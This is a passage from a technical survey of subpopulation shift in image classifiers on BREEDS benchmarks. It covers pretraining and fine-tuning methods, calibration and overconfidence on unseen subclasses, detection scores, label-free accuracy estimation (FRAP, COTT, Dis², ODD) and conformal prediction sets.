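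The 67.3% on Living-17 is therefore the fairest of these figures to compare with results on unseen subclasses. It is 7 points higher than standard training in the same study, which is half the gain achieved by the version that trained on target photographs.

### Networks pretrained on all of ImageNet

Many developers start from a network that someone else has pretrained, usually on data that includes the BREEDS target subclasses. If polar bears are a target subclass, for example, a contrastive network has trained on unlabeled photographs of them. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has trained on photographs labeled "ice bear", which is more specific than the label the test requires. A network trained on captioned web pictures has probably had both the animal and its name in its training data.

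Shen and colleagues measured how the unlabelled images seen in pretraining affect target accuracy. They took contrastive networks pretrained on all of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on each task's labelled source images. Target accuracy was 82.0% to 85.1% on Living-17 and 64.5% to 65.9% on Entity-30, depending on the pretraining method. When pretraining used only the task's own source and target images, the best results were 75.1% on Living-17 and 63.0% on Entity-30.

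The additional photographs help even though they show neither the source nor the target subclasses. Cai and colleagues offer a possible reason in an extension of their theory, where labels can spread from source to target through a third set of photographs that connects them. Living-17 uses only four of ImageNet's dog breeds, and the remaining breeds could link a papillon to a bloodhound through a series of intermediate breeds. But the wider set is also more than ten times as large as Living-17's training set of 88,400 photographs, and the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the larger set helps because it may produce better features.

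How developers train a pretrained network on the source also matters. Normally they add a last layer with random weights and then adjust the whole network, which is called fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues warned in 2022 that this can damage the pretrained features. They proposed linear probing then fine-tuning, which fits the last layer with the features frozen before adjusting the whole network.

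A network of the form f(x) = vᵀBx shows the problem. With squared error, one step of training on a source photograph x with label y changes the features Bu of any other photograph u by

−2η (vᵀBx − y)(xᵀu) v

where η is the size of the step. If u has nothing in common with x, then xᵀu = 0 and the features of u stay as they were. Training therefore moves the features of source photographs while leaving those of very different target photographs behind, and the last layer learns to fit the ones that moved. If v already fits the source well, the error vᵀBx − y is small from the start, and the features hardly move. A developer who wants to keep what pretraining taught a network about polar bears has good reason to fit the last layer first.

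Such methods make better use of the network's exposure to the target subclasses, but they don't remove that exposure. Testing on truly unseen subclasses would require pretraining the network again without the held-out images, as Garg and colleagues did in their source-only version.

### Human judgments of similarity

Another source of information is people's sense of which things belong together. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, built it into existing networks with a method called AligNet. It has three steps:

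1. Take a large network trained on captioned images, and adjust its features to match people's answers to an odd-one-out task, where they see three pictures and pick the one that fits least.
2. Use this "teacher" to judge a very large number of picture triplets drawn from ImageNet.
3. Fine-tune other networks, the "students", until their features give similar judgments.

The first step uses a small set of human answers, and the second generates many more from them with little extra effort. Most pretrained networks need this correction. One ImageNet classifier's features placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After AligNet training, lizards moved closer to other animals.

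This matters for hierarchy splits, where a network must group a new animal with its relatives rather than with things of the same colour. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained new last layers on the frozen features of several networks, before and after AligNet, and tested them on BREEDS. AligNet raised accuracy on all four tasks for every type of network, with the largest gain for an ordinary image classifier.

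A gain on BREEDS could come from both the human judgments and the strong teacher that the students imitate. Both seem to have helped on the odd-one-out task, where guessing scores 33.3%. One classifier agreed with people 34.9% of the time before further training, 47.5% after imitating the teacher without the human adjustment, and 60.5% after the full method.

The target subclasses were not new to these networks either. Some of the students are classifiers trained on labeled ImageNet images, and the triplets also come from ImageNet. AligNet's success on BREEDS is evidence that people's judgments help a network group animals and objects that were already in its training data. Testing whether the improvement extends to new subclasses would require a teacher and students that had never trained on them.

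### The methods side by side

The table compares each method's target accuracy with a baseline from the same study, because the studies differ in their networks, test photographs and training. The baseline is a network trained on the source labels alone, except in HaoChen and colleagues' study, where it is an ordinary last layer on the same contrastive features. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, source accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 90.9%. The last row repeats the result that Santurkar and colleagues got using target labels.

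| Method | Extra information | Living-17 target accuracy (%) | Entity-30 target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label propagation (Cai and colleagues) | Unlabelled target images, features from all of ImageNet | – | 56.7 → 72.6 |
| Contrastive pretraining (Shen and colleagues) | Unlabelled target images | 60.2 → 75.1 | 52.7 → 62.0 |
| The same, with wider pretraining (Shen and colleagues) | All of ImageNet, unlabelled | 60.2 → 82.0 | 52.7 → 65.9 |
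| Class averages as last layer (HaoChen and colleagues) | Unlabelled target images | 54.7 → 72.0 | 46.4 → 65.1 |
| Contrastive pretraining and self-training (Garg and colleagues) | Unlabelled target images, used twice | 60.3 → 82.2 | 55.8 → 72.0 |
| Last-layer retraining (Santurkar and colleagues) | Labelled target images | 58.2 → 86.0 | 51.2 → 77.6 |

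## Does a model's confidence warn that a subclass is new?

Self-training and contrastive pretraining need photographs of the target subclasses, so a developer first has to notice that new subclasses have appeared. Su and colleagues found that a classifier's confidence gives little warning of this. If a network trained on sloth bears and black bears had only 50% confidence in its answers on polar bears, a person could check those answers. But the networks in their study were almost as confident on unseen subclasses as on the ones they were trained on, even though they made far more mistakes.

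They trained five designs from random weights: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network from 2022. They tested all five on Living-17, Non-living-26, iNaturalist and ImageNet-25 (the 25 broad ImageNet categories). They also tested the two smallest models on CIFAR-100.

### What calibration error measures

A classifier's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Su and colleagues sorted the test photographs into 15 bins by confidence and calculated

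ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of photographs in bin b, n is the total number of photographs, acc_b is the accuracy in the bin and conf_b is the average confidence in the bin. For example, if a bin holds half of the photographs and has an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 88%, it adds 5 percentage points to the calibration error.

On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% on seen subclasses to 56.8% on unseen ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. A well-calibrated network with 84.4% confidence would make about 265 mistakes on the 1,700 photographs of unseen subclasses, but ResNet-50 made about 734. Its calibration error rose from 4.5 to 27.6 points. The latter figure equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy on unseen subclasses, so the network was overconfident in practically every confidence bin.

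The table gives results for ResNet-50, except on CIFAR-100, where the model is ResNet-18. Each cell gives the figure for seen subclasses, then the figure for unseen ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
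| Non-living-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

Calibration error was higher on unseen subclasses than on seen ones in all 22 combinations of network and dataset, by 5 to 28 points. The vision transformer, a newer design, had the highest calibration error on unseen subclasses in all four datasets where the researchers tested it, reaching 45.8 points on Non-living-26. But it was also the worst calibrated on seen subclasses.

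Each figure comes from a single training run, but a second run with different initial weights gave similar gaps. When Su and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of photographs, the rise in calibration error changed by only 0.7 points at most. Two other measures that don't use bins also got worse in every combination.

Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on unseen subclasses. If one picks a correct and an incorrect answer at random from ResNet-50's results on Living-17, the correct answer has the higher confidence 93% of the time for seen subclasses but only 75% of the time for unseen ones, where chance would be 50%. A system that accepts only confident answers therefore lets more mistakes through on unseen subclasses. Averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.4% for seen subclasses, down from 10.8% without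 a cut-off (an 87% reduction), and 24.8% for unseen ones, down from 43.2% (a 43% reduction).

### How corrupted images compare

Networks often become overconfident when their inputs change, so the result on unseen subclasses might be nothing special. To check, Su and colleagues compared new subclasses with image corruptions that cost ResNet-50 the same amount of accuracy:

1. Apply the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, at five levels of severity, to test photographs of the seen subclasses.
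2. Measure accuracy and confidence at each level.
3. For each corruption, interpolate between levels to find how much confidence the network has lost when its accuracy loss equals the loss on unseen subclasses.
4. Average the result over the corruptions.

A corruption counted only if the accuracy loss on unseen subclasses lay within the range that its five levels produced.

| Dataset | Corruptions used | Confidence lost to corruption (points) | Confidence lost to new subclasses (points) |
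|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

On every dataset, corruption lowered confidence more than new subclasses did. The iNaturalist comparison is the weakest, because most corruptions reduced accuracy more than the new species did, even at the mildest level. Corrupted images also made the network overconfident, but less than new subclasses did. On Living-17, accuracy fell by about 32 points with either change, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 13 points with corruption and 23 with new subclasses.

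A plausible reason is that blur or noise weakens the evidence for every class, while a sharp photograph of a new subclass can contain strong evidence for the wrong class. If a network distinguished dogs from wolves by their ears, a clear view of a papillon's erect ears would make it confident that the dog was a wolf.

### Can recalibration repair the confidence?

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores z for the classes by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

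p = softmax(z / T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence without changing which class has the highest score. With two classes and scores of 4 and 1, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. Developers choose T using held-out photographs, which in this setting can only show seen subclasses. Su and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which adjusts each class's score separately. The table gives ResNet-50's calibration error in points, again with seen subclasses first and unseen subclasses second.

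| Dataset | No repair | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 → 21.7 | 1.4 → 17.8 | 1.0 → 16.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.5 → 27.6 | 2.2 → 19.6 | 3.7 → 25.3 |
| Non-living-26 | 4.4 → 26.5 | 1.6 → 18.7 | 3.4 → 25.0 |
| iNaturalist | 10.3 → 19.3 | 1.4 → 8.3 | 4.8 → 12.5 |

Temperature scaling reduced the error on unseen subclasses by 18% to 57%, but a large gap remained. A developer who checked only the seen subclasses would wrongly conclude that temperature scaling had solved the problem.

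The temperature T that gave the best calibration was between about 2 and 3 for unseen subclasses, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for seen ones. When Su and colleagues fitted T to the labels of the unseen subclasses, which a fair test would withhold, calibration error there fell to between 2 and 5 points. But the same temperature made the network underconfident on seen subclasses, where calibration error rose to about 10 points, so no single T suits both groups. Changing T also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it mostly leaves their ranking by confidence unchanged.

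In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight datasets, including Living-17 and Entity-30. Their work came before that of Su and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first systematic study of calibration on unseen subclasses, and it tested repairs that Su and colleagues did not.

One of these repairs changes the training by combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation. Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% "bear" with a slightly lower value, which in these experiments was 95.3% on Living-17, and spreads the rest over the other 16 classes. Entropy regularisation penalises the network for concentrating probability on few classes. Before any recalibration, networks trained with both methods had half the calibration error of standard networks on the target data of Living-17 and Entity-30. Neither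 method alone was as consistent across the eight datasets.

Another fix adds irrelevant pictures to the photographs used to choose T. Roschewitz and colleagues used close-up images of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary photographs, and labeled each one as equally likely to belong to every class. For single networks, this gave the best calibration under shift on all eight datasets, even the medical ones. It probably works because a higher temperature fits the texture images better and also lowers confidence on everything else. The higher temperature does not help a network tell a polar bear from a familiar bear. Calibration on seen subclasses often got worse, as the experiment with the cheating temperature would suggest.

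Averaging the predictions of three networks also helped, especially when the researchers recalibrated each network first. In that case, the texture images no longer helped and sometimes made results worse. The best results came from averaging networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models such as CLIP, though the pretraining data probably included pictures of the target subclasses.

### Can a detector flag the new subclasses?

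A developer who knew which photographs showed new subclasses could apply a higher temperature to those alone. Su and colleagues tested three standard scores for finding them:

- **Maximum probability** is the network's confidence, where a low value suggests a new subclass.
- **The energy score** combines the raw scores of all the classes, before the network turns them into probabilities.
- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a photograph's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much the features normally vary.

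They measured how often a score ranked a random photograph of an unseen subclass as more likely to be new than a random photograph of a seen one. For ResNet-50, maximum probability did so 72% to 74% of the time on ImageNet-25 and the two BREEDS tasks, and 56% of the time on iNaturalist. The energy score did about the same or slightly worse. These figures fell by at most four points when the researchers kept only photographs that the network had classified correctly, which suggests that the scores were not just detecting mistakes.

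A model's confidence is too weak a signal of new subclasses to be of much use. A threshold on maximum probability that flagged 5% of photographs from seen subclasses flagged only 12% to 16% of those from unseen subclasses on the three larger benchmarks, and 6% on iNaturalist. If 100 of every 1,000 incoming photographs showed a new subclass, a detector with the higher rates would flag 45 familiar photographs and 12 to 16 new ones. Roughly three quarters of the flagged photographs would be familiar, and the detector would miss at least 84 of the 100 new ones.

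Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance, at 45% to 47%. Su and colleagues attribute this to the training labels. Training a network only on the label "bear" doesn't require it to separate different bears, so its features for them collapse together, and a new subclass looks like the seen ones. This explains a result near 50%, but not why the score fell slightly below it on all four datasets. The explanation also fits the confident mistakes. If a papillon's features land in the middle of the "wolf" group, the distance to the nearest class average is small even though the class is wrong.

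### What pretraining changes

Features from a broader training set partly solved the problem of detecting unseen subclasses. Su and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K and fitted a new last layer for the 25 categories of ImageNet-25. This task's unseen subclasses come from outside ImageNet-1K, so the pretraining had not used their labels.

| Measure on ImageNet-25 | From random weights | Pretrained and frozen |
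|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop (points) | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence drop (points) | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in calibration error (points) | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| New subclass ranked as newer by Mahalanobis distance (%) | 45.3 | 74.7 |

The pretrained network lost almost as much accuracy, but its confidence fell further and its features made the new subclasses easier to detect. Its calibration error still rose substantially.

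Training on narrow labels alone does not seem to produce this benefit. On CIFAR-100 and the two BREEDS tasks, Su and colleagues trained networks from random weights to classify the seen subclasses, then froze the features and fitted a last layer for the superclasses. The rise in calibration error changed by less than six points in every case, and by less than half a point for ResNet-50. The wider range of classes and images in ImageNet-1K may therefore matter more than its narrow labels, although the two experiments used different datasets.

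### What predicts overconfidence?

Overconfidence on unseen subclasses was far worse in some superclasses than in others. Superclasses in ImageNet-25 have from 1 to 117 training subclasses, and Su and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was generally much less overconfident in superclasses that had more of them. The rank correlation between the number of training subclasses and overconfidence was −0.82.

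| Superclass | Training subclasses | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9 → 17.3 | 17.2 → 56.3 |
| Beverage | 1 | 92.0 → 32.7 | 4.8 → 33.2 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3 → 19.3 | 7.6 → 60.0 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0 → 5.3 | 2.1 → 80.6 |
| Fruit | 13 | 92.7 → 71.7 | 2.2 → 11.4 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7 → 91.3 | 1.5 → 3.5 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7 → 96.0 | 1.4 → 2.2 |

In the extreme case, "big cat", the network almost never recognised big cats from unseen subclasses, yet it was very confident in its answers. ImageNet-25 also has a separate "cat" class, and competition between the two classes may partly explain this.

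Overconfidence fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training subclasses, so going from one subclass to four would halve it, and going from four to 16 would halve it again. Once the researchers accounted for n, accuracy on seen subclasses did not help predict overconfidence. But n gives only a rough estimate for a particular superclass. Fungus and beverage each have one training subclass, yet their calibration errors on unseen subclasses differ by 23 points.

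Superclasses with more subclasses also tend to have more training photographs, which could explain the correlation. Su and colleagues therefore ran the controlled test that keeps the number of photographs in each superclass the same. This test had already shown that accuracy improves with more subclasses.

| Training subclasses per superclass | Calibration error, seen (points) | Calibration error, unseen (points) | Rise (points) |
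|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 32.5 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 25.8 | 22.6 |

The rise in calibration error shrank from 31 to 23 points, which is good evidence that variety itself reduces overconfidence. But although a second subclass raised accuracy on unseen subclasses by almost 10 points, it left calibration error there nearly unchanged, so confidence must have risen about as much as accuracy. Living-17 and Non-living-26 have two training subclasses per superclass, which is close to the worst case. iNaturalist has much more variety, which may explain why overconfidence grew less there.

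### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Even if confidence cannot identify individual mistakes, a developer might use it to estimate a network's accuracy on a new batch of unlabelled photographs. The simplest estimate is the network's average confidence. On the Living-17 target, this would have put ResNet-50's accuracy at 84.4%, when it was actually 56.8%.

A better method estimates the error with a confidence threshold. If the network is wrong on 10% of source photographs, the developer finds the confidence level that 10% of those photographs fall below. If 30% of the target photographs fall below the same level, the estimated target error is 30%. The method requires confidence to have the same relationship to mistakes on the target as on the source, and new subclasses disrupt that relationship.

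Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in CLIP, the network trained on captioned web pictures, as an outside reference. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

1. CLIP compares each photograph with the names of the superclasses, which gives a probability for each one.
2. A temperature brings CLIP's probabilities as close as possible to those of the network under test.
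3. A weighted average combines the two sets of probabilities, with more weight on whichever model is more confident.
4. Each photograph gets a score for how well the network's own probabilities agree with the combined ones.
5. A threshold chosen on source photographs turns these scores into an estimated error rate.

The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error on unseen subclasses, in percentage points.

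| Method | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 22.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.9 |
| Confidence threshold | 11.1 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| COTT | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 5.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| CLIP's answers as labels | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

COTT measures how much the network's probabilities would have to change to match the source's mix of labels, then applies a threshold. It needs no outside model and did about as well as FRAP here. But like Cai and colleagues' addition to FixMatch, it relies on the source and target having the same mix of classes.

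In the last row, treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave better estimates than FRAP on all four tasks, although FRAP was better on average over the study's 18 test settings. CLIP, unlike the network under test, has probably seen the target subclasses in training. If CLIP's answers are accurate enough to evaluate the network, a developer should consider using them as the predictions instead.

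The errors do not come from unseen subclasses alone, because Li and colleagues built their BREEDS test sets from re-collected and corrupted versions of ImageNet. On seen subclasses with the same changes, average confidence was already wrong by 9 to 11 points.

An estimate with a small average error can still be too optimistic most of the time. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, instead calculate a limit that the true error should rarely exceed. They build on a method called Dis², which trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on source photographs and disagree with it as much as possible on target photographs. The critic stands in for the worst plausible set of correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, and provided that the real labels disagree with the network no more than the critic does,

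target error ≤ source error + (D_T − D_S) + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

D_T and D_S are the shares of target and source photographs on which the critic and the network disagree, and n_T and n_S are the numbers of target and source photographs. Suppose the source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the network on 40% of the target photographs and 2% of the source photographs. With 1,700 photographs of each kind and δ = 1%, the last term is 8 points, so the limit is 10 + 40 − 2 + 8 = 56%.

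Dis² trains its critic to disagree with the classifier on target photographs and agree with it on source photographs. When the two look alike, this can make the limit needlessly pessimistic. ODD trains another classifier to tell source from target, and gives less weight to disagreement on target photographs that look like source ones.

Mishra and Liu pool the four BREEDS tasks with other datasets, so they report no separate error for unseen subclasses. The figures below are for networks that were not trained to make source and target features alike.

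| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) | Estimates that did not overstate accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10 |
| Confidence threshold, using entropy | 6.6 | 29 |
| Dis² | 15.3 | 99 |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93 |

The threshold method was closer on average but overstated accuracy in 71% of cases. ODD overstated it in 7% of cases, by an average of 3 points in those cases.

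ODD's correction may work poorly on hierarchy splits, because it assumes that where source and target look alike, the network makes no more mistakes on the target than on the source. An ambulance that resembles the training minibuses would violate this assumption, because the two have different labels. The correction would then discount disagreement where the network is wrong. Mishra and Liu found a related problem in networks trained to make source and target features alike, where the share of accuracy estimates that were not too high fell to 73%.

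### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving a set of labels, such as "dog, wolf, fox" for an unclear photograph, instead of a single label with a probability. The method scores how badly each possible label fits the photograph and keeps the labels that score below a cut-off. The developer chooses how often the set should include the correct label, such as 95% of the time, and the method uses labeled calibration photographs to find the cut-off that achieves this. The chosen rate is guaranteed for new photographs if they come from the same distribution as the calibration ones.

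Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, extended the guarantee to cases where the mix of groups changes. They used the BREEDS hierarchy to sort ImageNet classes into groups, such as 26 groups of three classes, and varied each group's share of the test data. Their method estimates which groups a test photograph probably comes from and gives more weight to calibration photographs from those groups. Across 100 test mixtures, it kept the share of prediction sets containing the correct label close to the 95% target, while the standard method fell below the target on some mixtures.

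This experiment uses the BREEDS hierarchy but has no unseen subclasses. Every group in the test also appears in the calibration data, and the networks had trained on all the classes. Wang and colleagues' guarantee depends on this overlap, because it covers only new mixtures of the calibration groups. Su and colleagues point out that reweighting cannot be expected to help with a new subclass, because almost no calibration photographs resemble it.
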